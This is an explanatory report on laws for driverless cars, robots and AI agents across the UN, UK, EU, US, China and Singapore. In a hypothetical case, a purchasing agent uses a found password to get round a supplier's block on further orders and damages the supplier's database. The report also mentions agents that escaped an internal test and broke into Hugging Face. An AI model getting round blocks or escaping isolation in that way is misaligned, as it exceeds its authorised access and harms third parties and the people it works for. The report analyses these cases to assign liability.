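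When one country recognises another's approval, the judgement of the authority that granted it becomes very important. According to the meeting records in *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, a Swiss delegate asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also cover authorities that receive another country's approval. The British delegate answered that they would cover only the authority that grants it. A country without its own experts can therefore admit the cars, but it depends on the granting authority's assessment of a long technical file.

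In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. If no more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, the draft will count as adopted and should take effect around 30 January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no such waiting period, but it binds manufacturers only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start the process of adopting all or part of it, and a country that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing.

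### When the UN rules apply

The rules apply to vehicles with an automated driving system. The global regulation, as quoted by AUTOCRYPT, defines such a system as “the collective hardware and software capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task”. That task includes watching the road, deciding what to do and controlling the car, but not choosing the destination or planning the route. A level 2 car falls outside the definition because its driver must watch the road.

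The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, from features that do not. A car that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop.

Governments are already discussing how a car can tell that someone is ready to take over driving. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want the user to have responded appropriately and to be in a physical position to operate the controls, rather than just touching the steering wheel. This would be a considerable improvement, because someone can touch a steering wheel while half asleep. The proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would also make the car pause any film it is showing when the handover starts and let it take back control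 if the person drives unsafely.

### The competent and careful driver

Under the draft regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules do not set a single performance figure as a pass mark.

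The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most cars sold in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected that nobody can yet measure this standard. Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes two permissible approaches: comparing the car with a model of a reference driver, or checking the car's behaviour.

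The choice of assessment can determine whether a car passes. In the Santa Monica collision with a child, Waymo's car did better than the company's model of an attentive driver. But the car might fail a behaviour-based assessment, which could also cover whether it should have approached the school more slowly.

The alliance also criticised three duties in the draft that the forum's experts had approved in January:

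- **The car's driving "shall not cause collisions".** The alliance considers this unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. A careful reading of "cause" removes some of the difficulty, since a car that somebody else rear-ends at a red light has not caused the collision. But no number of clean test miles can prove that a rate is zero, so an authority still has to decide what evidence is enough.
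- **The car must comply with traffic rules.** American states and cities write these rules, and many require judgement. A car that refused to pass a red light when a police officer waved it through would be obeying the wrong rule.
- **After a collision, the car must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move.** The alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive. The duty would nevertheless have prohibited the Cruise car's decision to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

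The experts made further changes before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists mainly editorial changes to Regulation 185, as well as changes to its fallback and data recording requirements. The same records show that the experts also considered adding animals to the definition of other road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some experts worried that the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group postponed the question.

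### What the manufacturer has to prove

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding, assessing and reducing risks from design until the last car leaves service. UN News reports that these systems must pass an audit. An auditor might trace one known fault through the company's records to learn who reported it, who could have stopped the next software release, and why they did or did not.

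The manufacturer also has to test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It then submits a safety case for the car's operational design domain. The approval authority can run its own confirmatory tests, but these are only samples. The Japanese co-chair of the expert group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

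This emphasis on procedures suits open environments, where a manufacturer could tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests. But a company can have excellent procedures and still build a car that drives badly. The alliance argues that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety and depends on the people who carry out and review the work. It adds that the draft never defined "sufficient" testing, yet regulated simulation down to the qualifications of individual staff. Both complaints are reasonable, although a more exact pass mark would require measuring human driving, which the alliance considers premature.

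The safety case will be harder to write for "end-to-end" systems, which drive a car with a single neural network. If separate programs detect pedestrians, predict their movements and choose a speed, the manufacturer can present evidence for each. Japan told the expert group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems need less detailed maps and respond more flexibly, but that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. It proposed listing the problems first and then considering amendments, so specific requirements will not come soon.

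### Reporting after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars' performance and report to the authorities periodically and after certain occurrences. The cars must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

The reporting threshold has to exclude trivial incidents without missing safety faults. The draft counted injuries that needed "medical attention", which the alliance fears could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also counted collisions after which a vehicle had to be towed, although a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable. But counting only serious injuries would have missed Waymo's school-bus fault, which caused no reported collisions.

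The European Commission has presented research on warning signs before crashes. Using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, researchers tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front would rank the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Crashes are so rare that even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms. If an indicator flagged 80% of crashes and 10% of normal stretches of driving, then over a million stretches with 10 crashes it would give 8 correct warnings and about 100,000 false ones. Such indicators are better for detecting changes in a fleet's driving after an update than for judging a single event.

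A second phase of work, planned for 2026 to 2028, addresses failures of whole fleets. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for such failures. Britain has suggested possible rules for how a car behaves when expected remote help does not arrive. These rules would matter most in an event such as a city-wide power failure, when many cars need help at once.

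### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UN rules cover vehicle approval but leave each country to decide who is responsible for an accident. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both.

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A robotaxi could pass if its remote staff only respond to its requests for guidance, but not if a remote driver has to watch the road constantly, ready to brake.

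"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which ministers must set out in safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic rule. This second definition is more practical than the UN draft's unqualified duty to comply because a regulator can test whether a risk is low, but the regulator must still judge what risk is acceptable.

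If a self-driving car may need somebody to take over, the person in a position to drive is called the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. They cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it speeds. They lose this protection if the car properly asks them to take over and they fail to do so in time. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.

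An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer, must keep the car up to the test's standard. If nobody needs to be in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Perlo and colleagues describe these bodies as effectively standing in for the driver, though the law does not treat them as drivers in every sense. A regulator responds to a dangerous self-driving entity with orders, fines or withdrawal of its authorisation, rather than points on a licence. An injured person normally claims from the car's insurer, which can then claim against the company.

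Perlo and colleagues report that German law treats the person in a level 3 car as the driver, while at level 4 an owner-like "keeper" is strictly liable for injuries. Victims then know whom to claim from, but the keeper may be liable for injuries caused by a faulty software update they had no control over.

Much of the British system depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

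### The United States and China

No U.S. federal standard requires automated cars to pass a driving test. Federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to check its own compliance, and most deal with physical equipment such as brakes and seat belts. NHTSA has studied how 81 of these standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. States decide whether and where the cars may operate, so California could ban Waymo from its freeways without a federal decision.

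The UN's global regulation fits poorly into this system. The alliance argues that the regulation's safety case and audited procedures go beyond what a federal standard traditionally covers, which is the finished vehicle. It suggests putting documentation and reporting duties in other kinds of federal regulation. That would be legally possible, but it would require a separate rulemaking and overlap with the incident reports companies already submit. NHTSA has asked for permission to keep collecting those reports for another three years, with fewer demands on the companies.

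For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. The proposed chapters include roadworks, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, all areas where Waymo or Cruise cars have failed. NHTSA's main power comes later, when it can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall.

China has gone further in writing detailed, binding rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 30 July the country published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. It will apply to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later. For example, if the user of a level 3 car does not take over, the car must perform a manoeuvre to reduce the risk and must be able to change lanes to do it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in January a Chinese delegate described the national rules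 as based on the draft UN regulation but more detailed.

The table shows how three of these systems would handle a software update that makes a car drive past stopped school buses, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

| System | Before the update | After the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects its approval and, if so, returns to the authority | The manufacturer reports events above the thresholds, and the authority can withdraw approval |
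| UK Act, once fully in force | The self-driving entity must ensure that the car still passes the self-driving test | The regulator can order changes, impose fines or suspend authorisation |
| US federal law | The company makes its own decision | The company must recall the cars if the fault is a safety defect, and NHTSA can investigate |

Any of these systems could have missed the fault before release, because a company that checked only the changed component could honestly have reported that the update did not affect school buses.

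### The EU Machinery Regulation

Robots that are not road vehicles or aircraft fall under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory arms and household machines, and hazards including unsafe materials and people becoming trapped. The manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements and declare that the machine complies.

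The regulation explicitly covers "self-evolving behaviour", which means that a machine's behaviour can change through learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee, when it sells the machine, from the way it intends that behaviour to develop. Perlo and colleagues pick out further requirements for the controls of such machines:

- They must not let the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
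- They must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer or operator keeps for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

An independent body must assess systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function if their behaviour can evolve. If a robot used a learned network to recognise people and stop before touching them, that network would need independent assessment. If the same robot relied on a conventional sensor to stop and used learning only to fold laundry and load the dishwasher, this rule would not require anyone outside the company to examine the learned part, even though it could still cause the robot to put a knife within a child's reach.

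In its original form, the EU's AI Act treated AI as high-risk when it served as a safety component of a machine that needed independent assessment. Perlo and colleagues complain that the Act overlaps confusingly with the Machinery Regulation. For example, the Act requires companies to keep records for at least six months, while the Regulation requires a year. These requirements don't conflict, because a company that keeps its records for a year satisfies both. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, so for some time after January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will be the main law governing such machines.

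### Standards for different kinds of robot

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set broad duties, and engineers turn to technical standards for the details. These standards are voluntary, but in the EU, if a manufacturer follows a standard that the European Commission has recognised, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers risk assessment, safety functions and stopping for industrial robots. It suits a workplace where someone can plan the robot's area, fence off part of it and train the staff. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people more closely, such as one that helps somebody out of bed. Perlo and colleagues describe the standard's new version as emphasising reliable sensors, handling uncertainty and using several senses to verify a decision. A robot that helps somebody out of bed needs all of these because it can't keep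 away from people and has to tell a blanket from a hand.

Robots that balance on legs or wheels create a problem that older standards largely avoided. The usual response to an emergency is to cut power to the motors. A robot arm bolted to the floor can brake and hold its position, but a humanoid without power falls over. If a humanoid 1.6 metres tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second:

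v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.6) ≈ 6.9

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the robot's height. A safe stop for such a machine therefore has to include sitting or crouching down, which requires working motors and sensors when those parts may have failed. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. A household humanoid also has to stop without falling, and it may be near stairs or toddlers.

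### China's guidelines and draft standard for robots

In November 2026, China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots. The guidelines address learning more directly than the technical standards do. Global Times reports that if a robot can keep learning and adapt its behaviour, developers must consider how this affects people's ability to supervise it. They must define which decisions the robot may make itself, which belong to a human supervisor and when a person has to confirm an action. People must also be able to pause, adjust or stop any robot.

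These are sensible design questions. The developer of a household humanoid, for example, might let it practise folding shirts without permission but require confirmation before it uses a newly learned movement near the stove. However, the document is guidance for research and development, and the reported text includes no test of whether a supervisor could stop the robot in time.

China's industry ministry followed in early December with a draft mandatory standard on the ethics of humanoid robots. According to *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, robots would have to identify themselves as machines whenever they are switched on, obtain explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. One button would turn off their emotional modes. The robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech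 helped write the draft, which is open for public comment.

The reported provisions would regulate a robot's relationship with its owner more closely than its movements. A humanoid that identifies itself as a robot and asks permission before hugging someone could still fall on that person. Companies will have to follow the standard if the ministry adopts it, but the provisions on continued learning are in the non-binding guidelines.

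### Robots that learn after sale

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules are poorly suited to robots that are highly autonomous and keep learning. Cars are easier to regulate because they usually stay on roads, whereas a general-purpose robot may move between a kitchen, a shop and a school. The laboratories that now test a product's materials and locks cannot be expected to evaluate a robot's decisions, and it is unclear which regulator should. Perlo and colleagues also find few reliable benchmarks and no general law that requires companies to use them. They propose that national bodies require safety evaluations and certification before public use.

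Existing product-safety law is a substantial argument against a new licensing system for robots. Manufacturers may not sell a dangerous product, whether the danger comes from a sharp edge or a neural network, so the law does not need a special category for every invention. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to anticipate how a machine is designed to learn. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, treats a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" as relevant to its safety and requires companies to report serious accidents. Authorities can order a recall, and liability for harm, including under the EU's new rules on defective products, gives companies another reason to be careful. A licensing system might add little to these duties while delaying useful robots for disabled people.

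This reply refutes the claim that such robots are outside the law, but it is less convincing on how anyone can establish that a particular robot complies. A robot vacuum cleaner has a clear task and stays on the floor, so a tester can check whether it leaves its "defined task and movement space". If a humanoid's manufacturer defines the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", the limit excludes almost nothing. A narrower definition, such as carrying cold objects on one floor, would make testing easier but remove much of the reason for buying a general-purpose robot.

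When a machine learns after it is sold, its original tests become less informative, as they do after a software update. Suppose a humanoid learns at home to hand over cups faster because its owner praises quick service. The manufacturer should have foreseen faster movement, but the duty to foresee such changes doesn't specify how much change requires a new test. The requirement that people can always correct the machine is similarly unclear. Perlo and colleagues point out that it could mean stopping a movement at once or sending an update next month.

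A manufacturer could avoid much of the problem by letting a robot learn only within fixed limits on speed, force and location, and by testing larger changes centrally before sending them to customers. The robot would then be more like a car that receives software updates. Current law encourages this design but does not clearly require it.

EU drone rules settle who is responsible by requiring a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, even if the drone navigates by itself. Pilots of autonomous drones must also pass tests of knowledge and skill. Regulators could easily require a named supervisor for every household robot, but an owner who is asleep while the robot cleans cannot supervise it, and few owners could judge whether what the robot learned last week had made it less safe.

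The weakest part of the law is the information regulators receive after a product is sold. A robotaxi company can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven, but the general duty to report serious accidents with household robots does not provide a similar measure of how much the robots are used. If a regulator receives three reports of children scalded by robots carrying drinks, it cannot tell whether the robots had carried 10,000 drinks or 10 million, or whether all three had learned the same new way to hold a cup.

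## How the law treats software agents

Driverless vehicles usually need official permission before they carry the public, such as type approval in Europe or a state permit in California. Software agents generally need no such permission, so a company can release an agent that moves money or edits databases as soon as it considers the agent ready, and other companies can start using it immediately.

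Some legal duties concerning software agents apply before anything goes wrong, and ordinary law on contracts, negligence and computer crime applies afterwards. These duties can fall on the developer that trains the model, the vendor that turns the model into an agent with tools, or the deployer that gives the agent accounts and tasks. One company can fill all three roles.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition covers both a program that labels photographs and an agent that works on its own. The Act does not base legal duties on a system's level of autonomy.

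According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. It had published this view by 12 May 2026, when the law firm ECIJA summarised it in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

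Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the developer must document the model and give vendors the information they need to build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models, and it may treat a model's autonomy or use of tools as decisive.

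Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what the agent is for. The law firm Arthur Cox lists high-risk areas including critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. The vendor of a high-risk agent must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the agent and must keep its logs. These duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

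| Agent | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Orders office supplies | Not high-risk |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Puts applications in date order for a recruiter | Probably not high-risk, because the task is narrow and procedural |
| Decides whether somebody gets a loan | High-risk |

All four agents must avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, vendors of agents that deal with people have also had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission (2026) named agents alongside chatbots when it published guidelines on this duty.

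Even for most of the listed high-risk uses, the vendor checks its own agent and declares that it complies with the rules, without needing outside approval.

Classifying agents by use is difficult when a vendor sells one agent for almost any office task. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, advises companies to document an agent's job, including where its output will be used. If the vendor excludes recruitment but a deployer uses the agent to rank applicants, the Act transfers the vendor's duties to the deployer. A small employer with no access to the model would struggle to carry out those duties.

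The Act also generally exempts testing before a company puts a model on the market. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that distinction is hard to apply to an agent that escaped from an isolated environment. The duties for systemic-risk models, however, do cover risks from their development.

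### EU product liability from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether customers run it on their own computers or use it over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

Victims have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. The court can also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply needed security updates.

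An agent's vendor would normally count as its manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, so the directive is one of the clearer ways for a victim to hold a developer liable.

However, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes purely financial losses, and property and data used for work. If an agent deletes the only copy of somebody's family photos, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. A company that lost its sales records this way would have to rely on its contract or on national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

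### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework addresses agents more directly than the EU's laws do, but it is guidance rather than law. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework is mainly for deployers, who remain accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought from others.

A deployer should give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. The agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. Users should not be able to give the agent permissions they don't have themselves. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. For example, a deployer should block a forbidden tool instead of asking the agent not to use it.

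IMDA recommends human approval when an agent behaves unusually and before it takes high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. If the supervisor cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

Deployers should also release agents gradually, starting with trained users, more secure tools or lower-risk systems. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on non-critical systems. It also barred the agents from connecting to outside tools through MCP, a common protocol. It built central logging and tested its safeguards before extending access to other agencies. After release, deployers should keep logs that nobody can delete and set alerts for events such as repeated attempts at unauthorised access.

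The framework says little about physical systems. It defines agentic AI as software, mentions "controlling devices" as one use of tools, and gives an unusually long delivery route as an example of behaviour that should trigger a human check. It has no guidance on stopping distances or contact with people. Its advice on permissions would still suit software that assigns chores to a household robot.

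IMDA cannot fine a company for ignoring the framework, but the framework could still matter in court. According to interface, courts look at industry standards and official guidance when deciding whether somebody took reasonable care.

### Standards and developer laws in the United States

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agents' security, identity and connections to other systems. Companies have to follow NIST's standards only if a law or contract requires it.

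Two bills in Congress would expand NIST's role. A House bill would have it write standards within a year for identifying agents on a network, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act concerns agents that act for consumers on large platforms. Under that act, NIST would identify or develop ways for a user to give an agent limited consent, withdraw that consent and verify what the agent did, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

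Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes Senator Warner's bill as the first federal draft law on the power of agents. Under the bill, agents would owe their users duties of loyalty, so a platform's shopping assistant could not favour the platform. Goodman points out that the conditions for this are not yet in place. For example, an agent would need to understand a particular consumer's interests, and the consumer would need to be able to follow what the agent does.

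State laws on "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, place duties on developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

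These laws target catastrophic risk, which California defines as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They place no duties on a business that only deploys another company's agent, even if the business gives that agent access to all its accounts.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The White House calls the pledge "morally binding". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that, at a hearing the day after the signing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable because companies could stop feeling bound by it. Outside auditors could still find faults that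 a company has missed, but the accord gives injured people no new legal claim.

### A purchasing agent that exceeds its permission

Suppose a café chain asks its purchasing agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The agent misreads each confirmation page as an error and orders one chair 1,000 times (a mistake adapted from Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI*, 2026). Partway through, the furniture supplier's website blocks further orders. The agent finds a supplier employee's password in an old email, logs in to the stock database and removes the block. This corrupts the stock records, and the supplier loses $60,000 while it repairs them.

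The table shows what each company should have done beforehand.

| Company | Duties set by AI laws | Further precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | In the EU, documentation and, for systemic-risk models, risk management. In California, a published safety framework if the developer is large enough | Training the model to respect refusals and to stay within its authorised scope |
| Agent vendor | In the EU, avoiding prohibited practices and telling people when they are dealing with AI | Detecting repeated orders and letting customers set hard limits |
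| Café chain | None specific to this purchase in the EU, Singapore or California | A spending limit, approval for unusual orders, and no access to old emails |

Most of the precautions that would have worked best were voluntary. If the payment system had enforced a $1,000 limit, the agent would have stopped after 10 chairs. Without access to the old emails, it could not have used the password.

The supplier may then demand $100,000 for the chairs. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that, under a law in force in nearly every US state, an electronic agent can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The café chain could argue that 1,000 separate orders for one chair each were an obvious mistake. In a similar dispute in 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what a trading program's programmer knew. That program followed fixed rules, so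 the decision is less helpful for an agent that chooses its own steps.

The supplier could sue the café chain more easily than any other company for the damaged database. Dickinson Wright notes that US agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it, so the chain could not blame the agent as if it were a disobedient employee. California also bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The supplier would still have to prove that the chain was careless, for example because it gave the agent an inbox full of passwords. A court might reduce the award because the supplier's employee had emailed a password. If it held the supplier 25% responsible, a $60,000 award would fall to $45,000.

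Computer-crime law fits the case less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a victim with at least $5,000 in losses to sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and nobody at the café chain meant to enter the database. A bill announced in October 2026 would close part of this gap by covering operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

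The supplier could also sue the vendor over a defective product. Dickinson Wright cites a 2025 case in which a federal court let product-liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but US law often bars such claims when the loss is purely financial. The EU's revised product-liability directive would not cover the loss, because the supplier is a company and used the database for work.

If the café chain pays the supplier, it may try to recover the money from the vendor, but the contract will probably limit how much it can recover. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Mayer Brown expects customers to argue that errors like the chair loop amount to gross negligence, which can let them recover more than a contract's cap. If the cap were $6,000 and the argument failed, the chain would bear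 at least $39,000 of the $45,000 award. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability, and "unconscionable" limits to liability.

The model's developer is the hardest party to hold liable. It may have no contract with the supplier or the chain, and it can argue that the vendor's tools or the chain's permissions caused the loss. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, to trace responsibility through five sets of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken after release. In the example, his framework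 would direct attention to whether training had rewarded the model for getting round refusals, which a supplier could rarely prove without access to the developer's records.

Courts may soon answer some of these questions. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither case directly concerns a customer's agent, so the café chain's legal position could remain uncertain even if OpenAI loses both.

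### The case for licensing by autonomy

Some researchers want duties to depend on how much an agent does by itself. interface proposes five levels of autonomy, modelled on British law for self-driving vehicles. The user would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and developers and vendors would bear more as the user's control decreased. Licensing would go further by requiring permission before an agent could operate above a certain level. A regulator could grant that permission through an autonomy certificate or a limit like Osogami's on unsupervised actions.

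Licensing has an advantage over lawsuits when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $10 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. But the start-up cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

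Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem without requiring a licence. Under a proposal from interface, insurers would pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion of a scheme for catastrophic AI risks that would draw on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. If the start-up had to carry $1 billion of cover, an accurately priced premium would be at least $1 million a year. That premium would give the start-up a much stronger reason to take care, but insurers have little data on rare AI disasters to use in setting it.

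Lawsuits also depend on the victim finding out whose agent did the damage. Australia might never have learnt of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. A register could help victims trace an agent without the delay of a licence. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner's bill would create a federal register of trusted agents, though registration alone would not show that an agent is safe.

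The main problem with basing licences on autonomy is that it predicts harm poorly. The purchasing agent would have had less autonomy if an employee had to approve every order, but a bored employee could still have approved all 1,000. Vendors also often change their agents' default settings. If every change needed a new licence, small companies might struggle to compete with those that can afford a permanent licensing department.

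### The case for regulating by use or harm

Rules based on use avoid this problem by focusing on important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. They let a company automate its stationery orders without asking a regulator. But the purchasing agent had a harmless purpose and still damaged a database because of the systems it could access. A regulator that considered only the agent's purpose would have had no reason to examine it.

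Liability for harm covers any use, including ones that nobody foresaw. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley argues that AI companies would train agents more carefully if they had to pay for the damage. Companies also know their products better than a licensing office, so they can choose the cheapest effective precaution. In the café example, that might be a limit on repeated orders, which an engineer could add in an afternoon.

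This incentive works only if victims can prove their claims, and Keith reports that this is difficult in several situations, including when multiple parties have modified an open-source model and when no person intended the harm. Small losses also weaken the incentive. If an agent overcharges a million people by $2 each, few will sue, although a consumer regulator could act for all of them.

For most business agents, enforced spending and access limits and clear liability seem proportionate, because a company could pay for the likely losses. Prior approval is easier to justify for models that could cause more damage than any company could pay for. The abilities and access of those models are better grounds for requiring approval than their level of autonomy.

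A 2025 Senate bill comes close to this. It would require developers of advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). A House bill from July 2026 would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Approval before deployment would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because the main model involved was for internal use only, according to Dickinson Wright. A shutdown order would have come too late, because OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after it had ended.
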